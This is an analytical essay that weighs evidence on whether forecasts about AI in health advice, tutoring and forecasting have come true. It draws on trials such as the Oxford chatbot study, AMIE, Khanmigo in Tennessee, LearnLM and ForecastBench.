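The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the chatbots were well over a year old by the time the results appeared. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the tested model and, citing internal data, that its current models were significantly better at health questions. In the same article, Ethan Goh, who led the trial of GPT-4 and treatment decisions, said people may ask about made-up illnesses differently from their own. That could bias the result in either direction, because someone in real pain knows where it hurts without checking a scenario but may be too frightened to describe it calmly.

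The objection that the chatbots were old is weaker for naming conditions than for choosing what to do. Working alone, the 2024 chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. To help users more with this, a newer chatbot would have to ask better questions and make its main point easier to notice. The 2024 chatbots chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, which left much more room for improvement.

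Tests on written cases do not clearly show that newer models give better advice. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compares 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, with ten attempts at each. The best model, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 78% of the time, but newer models were no better overall.

OpenAI launched a health service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026), which covers later models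 including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, points out that the 52% figure rests on only four cases. The triage test used 16 versions of each case, and about 33 of the 64 answers were wrong. A chatbot that misjudged two of the four cases every time would produce nearly the same percentage as one that misjudged all four half the time, but the two chatbots would need very different fixes.

None of these tests involved a person seeking help. A Chinese trial did, and its results were better than Oxford's even though its tool, LungDiag, also ran on GPT-4o. *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, gives the results. The researchers recruited 2,400 adults without medical training between April and June 2025. As in the Oxford trial, participants worked through imaginary cases with either the AI tool or ordinary web search. They answered 81.2%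 of the diagnosis questions correctly with LungDiag and 54.5% with web search. On questions about what level of care the patient needed, the figures were 53.4% and 47.1%.

An old model can therefore help people a great deal with diagnosis. However, LungDiag had an added layer of knowledge about lung disease, and the trial covered only respiratory illness, which probably made the task easier than the Oxford study's mix of conditions. The researchers also switched off AI features in the control group's search engines. People improved by only 6.3 points at choosing the right level of care, less than a quarter of the gain in diagnosis.

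Google researchers have tested a more direct remedy for patients who leave out information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their real symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before offering possible diagnoses. They report that these four were 27.6% more accurate on average. Accuracy was 77.5% when the chatbot followed a standard list of medical questions and 72.1% when it made up its own, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

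"Accurate" here means that the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a health professional. Only 1,228 users reported one, and clinicians checked 517 of those cases. The experiment gives good evidence that interviewing reduces the first of Oxford's two losses. It did not measure whether users picked the right suggestion out of the five or made a better decision afterward, which is where the Oxford participants lost the most. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether any version was better than a web search. Google's newer experiment, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), has the same limitation because its three groups used the same app with different instructions to the AI.

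The gap between the information a chatbot can provide and what its user learns has probably narrowed for systems built to interview people. The evidence doesn't show whether it has narrowed for people using general chatbots in late 2026. Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would answer that. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a similar registered trial, nearly five times as large, that compared the Chinese model DeepSeek with web search. It finished in July 2025, so its results will describe a model that is now old.

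### A chatbot in a Boston clinic

Google has also tried a medical chatbot, AMIE, on patients with appointments. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed people up to five days before an urgent visit to a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. It asked about their symptoms, summarized their answers so that they could correct any mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. One hundred patients finished the chat between April and November 2025, and 98 of them attended their appointments.

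A physician watched every conversation live over a video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the chatbot might cause harm, or if the patient asked to end it. The physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three cases, once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats.

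None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, which is reassuring but limited evidence. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). The true rate could therefore be close to 3%, which would be far too high for a service that millions use without a physician watching. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Patients needed a computer, and their main language had to be English.

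Eight weeks later, doctors reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it among its suggestions (up to seven) for 90% of patients, in its first three for 75%, and first for 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so AMIE was judged against a doctor's opinion, and often that doctor could have read AMIE's suggestions beforehand. If a suggestion swayed the doctor, it would have been counted as correct. Accuracy was high for both groups, but somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

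Independent physicians, who did not know which answers came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinic staff's, but found the staff's plans more practical and better value for money. Staff who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and several compared AMIE's work to that of a third-year medical student.

The study had no comparison group. Every patient talked to AMIE before seeing a doctor, so nobody can tell whether their care was better than it would have been with the doctor alone. The setup was also expensive because it needed one doctor to watch the chat and another to treat the patient.

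### Do patients end up healthier?

All the results so far concern answers rather than whether patients recover. Trials that follow people's health are much harder to run. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that research on symptom-checking chatbots relied mostly on what people said they thought or intended to do. Few researchers had observed whether users followed the advice or went to a doctor.

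The most relevant trial took place in Kenya, where OpenAI has worked with local clinics. The AI's users were clinic staff, not patients. They wrote better plans with it, but treatment did not fail less often. One explanation is that many patients recover whatever the staff do, and some don't recover even with perfect treatment.

A benefit to patients could be hard to detect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 4% of patients are still ill after treatment, and staff mistakes cause a quarter of those cases. An assistant that prevented one in six of these mistakes would cut the share of patients still ill from 4% to about 3.83%. Researchers would need more than 200,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A trial of ordinary size could easily miss this benefit, though the benefit would also be much smaller than the improvement in written plans might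 suggest.

AI has done better for patients on narrower tasks. The insulin trial that Emanuel and his co-authors cite measured how soon patients reached the right dose, which matters directly to them. The voice assistant had one drug to adjust and regular readings to guide it, and it didn't have to diagnose anyone from a few typed sentences.

AI is already used for similar tasks outside trials. Utah has a program in which AI renews prescriptions, and Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston, uses AI for patients' first contact. A renewal avoids most of what went wrong in Oxford, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The remaining risk is that a change goes unnoticed, such as a new side effect or a second medicine that interacts badly with the first. First contact is riskier because the patient has to explain the problem from the beginning.

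Companies have dealt with that risk in different ways. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A physician has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI limits its systems to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has them hand patients over to nurses. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) warns that developers are now reporting "autonomous" systems for primary and emergency care, and argues that current models are not safe for sorting new patients with little or no clinician involvement. Its main evidence is the Oxford trial. That trial is a fair reason to demand testing with real patients, but it used older models, so it is a weaker reason to expect every new system to fail.

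### Free, fairly common, and how good?

Access has grown quickly. Science News reported that ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 40 million health questions a day by early 2026. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives a more recent West Health and Gallup figure of one in four people. The two polls may have asked different questions, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of growth. By either figure, asking AI about health is now common, though most people don't do it regularly.

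Most of these users can get answers for free, using the basic versions of ChatGPT and its main rivals. The US government also has its own chatbot, America.gov. In September 2026 the physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 health questions for CBS News and got both correct and incorrect answers, as she reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Using AI can take longer, though. In the Chinese trial, people with LungDiag took a median of 527 seconds, 66 seconds longer than those searching the web.

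Gates's forecast has largely come true on access more than eight years before its deadline, at least for people with an internet connection, but the advice is not yet "great". In the two trials that compared AI with web search, people did worse at naming conditions with general chatbots and much better with a specialized tool. The benefit in deciding where to seek care ranged from nothing measurable to about six percentage points, and participants still chose wrongly about half the time.

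Neither trial had a group that consulted a family doctor or a group with no source of advice. For people who never see a doctor and may have no good website in their own language, a chatbot that is right half the time could be a large improvement, or it could give dangerous false reassurance. A trial with these people would have to track what they did after getting advice, because correct advice to go to a hospital helps only if they can reach one.

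## Has AI tutoring delivered what was promised?

Tutoring is the other half of Gates's forecast, and much of the hope for it goes back to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984). The paper described experiments in which two doctoral students at the University of Chicago compared three ways of teaching the same material. Some students learned in a conventional class of about 30 and took occasional tests for marks. Others learned in an equally large class that used mastery learning, in which students take frequent short tests and correct what they haven't understood before moving on. The rest had a tutor, sometimes shared with one or two other students. The average tutored student finished two standard deviations (SD), or "two sigma", above the average student in the conventional class, ahead of about 98% of that class. mathchops, in *A Lesson For AI Tutors*, compares this to raising a score on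 the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from 1100 to 1500.

Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* reports that nobody has replicated the two-SD result and points out that it "wasn't just tutoring". The tutored students also took short tests and corrected their mistakes, as did the mastery-learning class, which gained about one SD without tutors. None of the 96 tutoring studies in a 2020 review found an effect of two SD or more. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) summarizes the research and puts the average effect in randomized trials at about 0.3 SD. That would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile.

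Large programs do even worse. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 282 randomized trials and found effects only a third to a half as large as average in the studies that most resembled big American programs. If the average effect is 0.3 SD, that would be 0.10 to 0.15 SD. A Nashville program with nearly 7,000 students produced modest gains in reading and none in mathematics, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*.

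Two standard deviations is a harsh standard for AI tutors, since human tutors don't meet it either, but it is the one Sal Khan invoked.

### Khan's forecasts

Khan runs Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and exercises. OpenAI gave Khan Academy early access to GPT-4, and in 2023 Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, a chatbot that guides students with hints and questions instead of giving them answers. In a TED talk that year, Khan said AI was about to bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student on the planet a personal tutor. He cited Bloom's study and suggested that AI could eventually turn an average student into a standout, according to Star-Telegram's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a reprint of an interview by the education news site Chalkbeat. Khan Academy's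 *Sal Khan’s 2023 TED Talk* also quotes him as saying that, for this to happen, people would have to "fight like hell for the positive use cases."

The talk gave no deadline, so nobody can say its forecast has been proved wrong. Khan did give a date when he predicted that AI tools would cut 90% of teachers' administrative tasks by the end of 2024. A year later he moved the date to 2034, according to Meyer (2026), in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*. Meyer is a harsh critic of Khanmigo, but there is little doubt that the original forecast failed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 52 studies of AI in education for Stanford University, describe a trial with 259 science teachers in England. ChatGPT and a guide to using it cut the teachers' lesson preparation time by 31%, or 25 minutes a week, with no loss of quality. That saving is useful, but it applies to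 one task and is far smaller than the 90% cut Khan predicted across all administrative tasks.

In April 2026 Khan told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been "a non-event" for many students because "they just didn't use it much." He compared offering it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which some will do and most won't. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said she was not yet seeing a revolution in education.

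Many people took this as an admission that AI tutoring had failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan replied that he had meant only the first version, which had not changed learning as much as many people hoped. He said Khanmigo had behaved like a human tutor for the students who engaged with it, and that a redesigned version would, without being asked, prompt students to explain their thinking. He also conceded that some of what he had imagined would come more slowly and some might never work. This clarification is reasonable, but it changes the forecast. Between 2023 and 2026, the important step shifted from giving every student a tutor to getting students to use one.

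### What the trials compared

Researchers have tested AI tutors against quite different alternatives, and the headline results make little sense without them.

The most impressive result comes from a physics course at Harvard. Gregory Kestin and colleagues gave each student two lessons in random order, one in a class built around active problem-solving and one with an AI tutor designed for the course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports that students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low put the learning gains at roughly double those from the class. The blog Live in the Future gives the advantage as 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations for the 194 students, who spent 49 minutes with the tutor instead of 60 in class. An active class is a much more demanding comparison than an ordinary lecture. But the students took the test right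 after the lesson, and it covered only that lesson, so the result can't show whether they would have kept using the tutor or remembered the physics later in the term.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which Google and the mathematics platform Eedi compared AI with human tutors. The trial ran from May through June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. Some students received a hint that experts had written in advance, and the others went straight into a text chat. The chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. A human tutor could approve, edit or replace each of the model's messages before the student saw it. The table shows how many students then answered correctly.

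| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question on the topic after getting help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because students faced a new problem with no help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 1.4-point lead for the humans to a 12.4-point lead for LearnLM. The safest conclusion is that tutors who check AI's drafts do about as well as tutors working alone. The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages with at most a character or two changed, and found five factual errors in total. This is strong evidence that AI can write what a good tutor would write, but it doesn't show how well AI would do unsupervised, because people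 had to change nearly a quarter of the messages.

The longest of these trials was in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 ordinary middle schools from 2024 to 2026. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended a remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes each day. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend that time on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the other grades continued their usual sessions. The program raised scores by an average of 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.08 in the second year, when students practiced more.

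Khanmigo may have contributed nothing to the measured gain of 0.08 SD. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier estimates that an hour of Khan Academy practice without it produces a gain of 0.0047 SD in the average classroom and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that made best use of the time. Students in the program averaged 10.8 hours of practice in the second year, so the expected gain without an AI tutor was 0.05 to 0.09 SD.

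In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan says the number to focus on is a larger one from the same trial, 0.14 SD, which he describes as the gain for students who stayed in the remedial program for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it somewhat differently, by dividing the effect on everyone (0.084 SD) by the share of the time that students spent in the program, about 60%. Comparing only the students who stayed would have understated the benefit, because students left when their scores improved, so those who stayed were disproportionately the ones the program had helped least. The 0.14 figure is too high if students kept benefiting after they left, and it is no more certain than the smaller figure, because both come from the same comparison. Khan is right, though, that the trial did not compare Khan Academy with nothing, since teachers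 in 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software with the students who didn't get Khanmigo.

A shorter experiment isolates AI's contribution better. In the version that Walker and colleagues summarize, Oreopoulos and other researchers had 6,997 students in 20 American middle schools practice mathematics on a learning platform, some with an AI tutor and some without. The students with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions, and did no better overall on a later test. They did better on one of the practiced questions, but only if the platform had made them get three in a row right before moving on.

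The worst result is from a trial of 2,379 students at the University of Maryland. In the fall of 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses, in subjects from English to biology (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it, and participation on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The loss in grades was greater for students whose parents had not been to college.

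A drop of 0.37 SD would move an average student to about the 36th percentile, a surprisingly large harm from an optional tool. However, only 30 professors took part, so a few strict graders in one group could have changed the result a lot. Grades are also less comparable than scores on a common test, and in some courses they may include marks for participation. The researchers suggest that the assistant displaced activities students would otherwise have done, which fits the fall in participation. Even if the true loss is much smaller, the trial does not support the idea that adding a tutor can do no harm.

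### Who starts the conversation

Much of the gap between the British and Tennessee results is probably due to how chats started. On Eedi, the British platform, a chat opened whenever a student in the tutoring group got the first question wrong, while students in Tennessee had to click to start one.

Oreopoulos and Low matched students' messages to their exercises for the second year, and found that 96% tried Khanmigo at least once. The median student then messaged it on a third of the days they practiced and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. What students wrote was often not much of a conversation either:

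- 39.4% of messages were bare answers to a question from Khanmigo, such as a number.
- 24.2% were clicks on suggested prompts.
- 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.
- 12.6% were low-effort replies, such as "idk" or a request for the answer.
- 9.3% were off-task, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

Students' bare answers are ambiguous evidence of disengagement, because cooperative students also reply briefly to a tutor that keeps asking questions. How rarely students chat with the tutor is stronger evidence. LearnLM's chats after a mistake raised success on the next topic by 10 points compared with a written hint. If every such chat were that useful but students chatted after only 17% of their mistakes, the average benefit would be 1.7 points, which would be very hard to detect in a school's test scores.

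Younger children used AI even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools, where students were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among those who were meant to work alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it. Including non-users, average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, compared with the provider's recommended 30. The children who used it tended to be stronger readers.

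Both trials compared students working alone with students who had someone beside them to encourage them. The helpers didn't teach reading and spent part of each session on check-ins, but their students still used the tutor for one to four minutes more each week and read 71% to 80% more stories. Reading scores did not improve. Both groups used the tutor so little that the trials provide almost no evidence about whether it works. "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out," Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

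People disagree about whether students or chatbots are to blame for this. DiCerbo told Chalkbeat that "Students aren't great at asking questions well." Meyer doubts that this is true of children, and thinks chatbots are bad at inviting questions and understanding them. Results from an Arizona school district give his view some support. About half of its 6,000 middle-school students solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a practice site where teachers choose the problems and students can talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay reports that those students scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less. But students weren't randomly assigned to use Goblins, and the more motivated ones may have done better anyway. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, close to the 5% or so that researchers expect of educational software.

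Low use isn't the whole explanation. If it were, tutors that offer help unprompted should do much better, and the early evidence that they do is weak. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically shortly after each page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students in Tennessee wrote to it. Walker and colleagues cite a trial with 90 programming students in which a tutor that offered help unprompted did no better than one that waited for requests. In the large middle-school experiment, using the AI tutor took time away from practice. Khanmigo's full redesign does more than open a window automatically, but it reached school districts only after the Tennessee trial had ended, so it hasn't yet had a fair test.

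### Help now, or learning later

AI can also improve a student's work without teaching the student anything. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but 17% worse on an exam they took without it. A version that withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' guidance avoided the harm. Walker and colleagues review this trial and another in an American university mathematics course, where students with AI feedback got better homework marks but no better exam results. SCALE Initiative's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in 2026 that gains made with AI often disappear or reverse once students lose access to it.

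The British trial shows a milder version. Students who had chatted with LearnLM were almost 28 points ahead of those who had read a hint on a second try at the same question, and 10 points ahead on the next topic. The lead shrank partly because some of what helps with one problem doesn't carry over to another.

The Turkish trial suggests building tutors that refuse to give answers, as Khan Academy had already done, but some students dislike them. A geometry teacher in Indiana told Chalkbeat that her students found Khanmigo frustrating partly because it wouldn't tell them the answer, and one student in Tennessee wrote that there was no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. When the British tutors changed LearnLM's messages, their most common reason (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace before the student lost patience with its questions. A person can notice when a child has had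 enough, but a chatbot that always withholds the answer may protect learning only for students who keep using it.

Chatbot tutors may not need to withhold answers. In another experiment in the Stanford review, 199 American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the correct answer and an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. They had signed up through a website that recruits research participants, so they were probably more willing to read an explanation than a 13-year-old in a remedial class would be. Whether students have to attempt a task first may matter more than whether the chatbot reveals the answer. These students had to attempt each task before they saw the answer, while the Turkish students could get GPT-4 to do the work for them.

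The effect of AI tutoring also depends on what students would otherwise be doing. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in 11 schools in Ghana, where two sessions a week raised learning by about 0.36 SD. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students gained 0.26 SD over eight weeks when teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their mathematics lessons. Both gains are several times the Tennessee effect. Educational software without AI has also tended to help most where it replaces especially weak teaching. The students in Sierra Leone worked in pairs on goals set by their teacher, so use didn't depend on a struggling child deciding to ask for help. But students who were already ahead gained more, even though the tool was meant to close gaps.

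### What 52 studies add

The Stanford review is the best check on whether these trials are typical. It screened 1,686 papers and kept the 52 with good evidence of cause and effect, 42 of which were about AI for students. It found that AI is more promising when students use it to understand something than to produce work, but neither use consistently improves learning. Students often enjoy working with AI, or think they are learning more, even when their results are no better.

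The review can't settle much about schools. Only 10 of the 52 studies took place in American schools below college level, according to Education Week, and many of the rest lasted a single session with a few dozen undergraduates. The five newest American school studies of AI for students point in different directions:

- Two studies of Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool that teachers use as part of their lessons, found higher scores on state English tests. Neither assigned students at random.
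- In an experiment with 58 high-school students, an interactive AI version of a textbook chapter beat the ordinary digital one, both immediately and several days later.
- The experiment with 6,997 middle-school students found no overall benefit.
- A study of 3.2 million answers on a mathematics platform suggests harm. After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot, and then did worse on that kind of problem when someone was watching.

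Walker and colleagues stopped collecting papers in June 2026, so they did not include the Tennessee or Maryland trials. Adding them would make the picture less favorable, because both trials are far longer than most of the studies with good results. None of the 52 studies shows whether gains last for years.

### Against Bloom's two standard deviations

The table compares the measured effects with Bloom's. The last column gives the percentile an average tutored student would reach among untutored students.

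| Study | Comparison | Effect (SD) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, human tutoring | Conventional class | 2.0 | 98th |
| Human tutoring, average of trials | Mostly usual teaching | about 0.3 | 62nd |
| Harvard, one physics lesson | Active class | 0.73 to 1.3 | 77th to 90th |
| Ghana, mathematics by WhatsApp | No AI tutor | 0.36 | 64th |
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Standard lessons | 0.26 | 60th |
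| Tennessee, a school year | Other remedial practice | 0.06 to 0.08 | 52nd to 53rd |
| Maryland, a semester | Same courses without AI | −0.37 (grades) | 36th |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. A test written for one lesson will usually show a bigger effect than a general mathematics test at the end of a year, and that alone could account for much of the difference between the Harvard and Tennessee results. Still, none of the AI trials came near two SD except over a single lesson, and the longest one in schools found about a thirtieth of that. The transformation Khan predicted had not happened by the end of 2026, and his deadline for teachers' paperwork passed two years ago.

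The forecast held up on supply. AI can write tutoring messages that experienced tutors are mostly happy to send, and Tennessee's license for Khan Academy and Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year, compared with several thousand dollars for intensive human tutoring. Khan expected students to make use of the tutoring, but after the Tennessee results he told Chalkbeat, "What this has put in huge spotlight is how much motivation matters."

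It is still unclear whether AI tutors can match human ones, because none of these trials compared them directly over a school year. The Tennessee trial lasted long enough but compared Khanmigo with other remedial work. The British trial compared AI with human tutors, but it lasted only two months and a person checked every message. Intensive human tutoring raises results by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, so an unsupervised AI tutor would have to do several times better than Khanmigo did in Tennessee to come within 0.05 SD of human tutoring. Khan Academy's partner districts are using the redesigned version for the first time this school year, and their results won't be available before mid-2027.

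## Have law, software and other expert work followed the forecasts?

Forecasting is the easiest field in which to check predictions about AI doing expert work. Governments and companies pay superforecasters for probabilities, which can be scored exactly once the outcomes are known, unlike a doctor's or a tutor's advice. Several people have also predicted a date by which AI would match the best human forecasters.

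### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published in October 2025, opened with two predictions of when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. The institute's evidence came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on yes-or-no questions about the future. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap would close in roughly 15 months. The institute projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

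In February 2026, the institute published forecasts from LEAP, its expert panel, of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The same month, Metaculus (2026) projected when AI would pass its community of forecasters and then its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records.

| Forecaster | What AI would do | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | Match top forecasters | 2035 to 2040 |
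| Tyler Cowen | Match top forecasters | 2026 or 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, trend line | Match superforecasters on ForecastBench | Late 2026 |
| LEAP, median superforecaster | Beat superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2028 |
| LEAP, median expert | Same | 2030 |
| LEAP, median member of the public | Same | 2033 |
| Metaculus, trend line | Pass the Metaculus community | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, trend line | Pass the Pro Forecasters | Mid-2027 |

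In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" because they gave the earliest date in the panel. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The full LEAP report showed that many who expected AI to pass the benchmark early also thought this would mean little. The superforecasters' score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, with scores statistically adjusted for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sports or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck. If a slightly inferior system had a 5% chance of coming out ahead in any one test, it would have a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent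 tests.

Good Judgment is right that people can forecast an early date without being enthusiastic. They may expect AI to pass an exam in 2028 because they think the exam is easy. But this objection doesn't change the forecast dates, and the blog post did mention that panelists disagreed about what the milestone would mean.

The milestone was nearly reached within five months. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched them in May on questions that software generates from data series. The leading system, from Cassi AI, now also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often concern one-off events. The institute called this parity rather than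 victory because the margins of error overlap. Its trend line was therefore a few months too slow, Cowen was right, and Silver's range looks at least nine years too late. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 also looks cautious, although LEAP asked when AI would win, not when it would draw level.

### Did the AI forecast, or copy the market?

Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with people who, two years earlier, had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. It also pointed out that some of the "market" questions needed little judgment, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Its most serious complaint was that entrants could copy the market, because ForecastBench shows them the current market price for each market question. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation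 of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line* using the benchmark's own data. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. The superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 questions, so the difference between the two is far too small to show which did better.

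The institute also ran its own simple AI forecasters with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 points, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market. Copying the price unchanged would have scored slightly higher, at about 71. Cassi's system seems to have improved on the market price, but clients can read that price for free. They mostly need forecasters for questions that have no market price, and this part of the benchmark gives no evidence about those.

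Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which superforecasters beat the market on US interest-rate decisions, while an AI system only matched it. In September 2025, the superforecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut when the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. They were right, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to show a reliable advantage.

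### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in its seasonal cup, which no AI had won before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

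However, the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best in the world. Before the cup ended, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compared such tournament successes to exhibition results. A year earlier, the forecaster had thought that AI was not close to skilled human forecasters, but he had since changed his mind, partly because of AI's capacity for research. For one question, the startup's system had read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

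A stricter contest between a team of ten Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best bots ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the next quarter, 17.7 in early 2025 and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25. A straight line through the first four results would have predicted a widening gap, so the two trend-based forecasts that did well here had some luck in which series they extended.

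Metaculus's date of mid-2027 for AI to pass the professionals hasn't come yet, and tying with them doesn't count as passing them. The date may still prove too late. It is only partly comparable with the team contest, though, because Metaculus based it on individual models with a standard prompt, while developers build the contest's bots specially for forecasting. The team's result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.1 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

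Some developers point to trading profits instead. Hindustan Times reports that one of them turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. In a fair market, the chance of multiplying money that much is at most about 1 in 55,000, so his profit would be strong evidence of more than luck if he had been chosen beforehand. But people noticed him because he won, and a large exchange has enough traders for a few to make extraordinary gains by chance.

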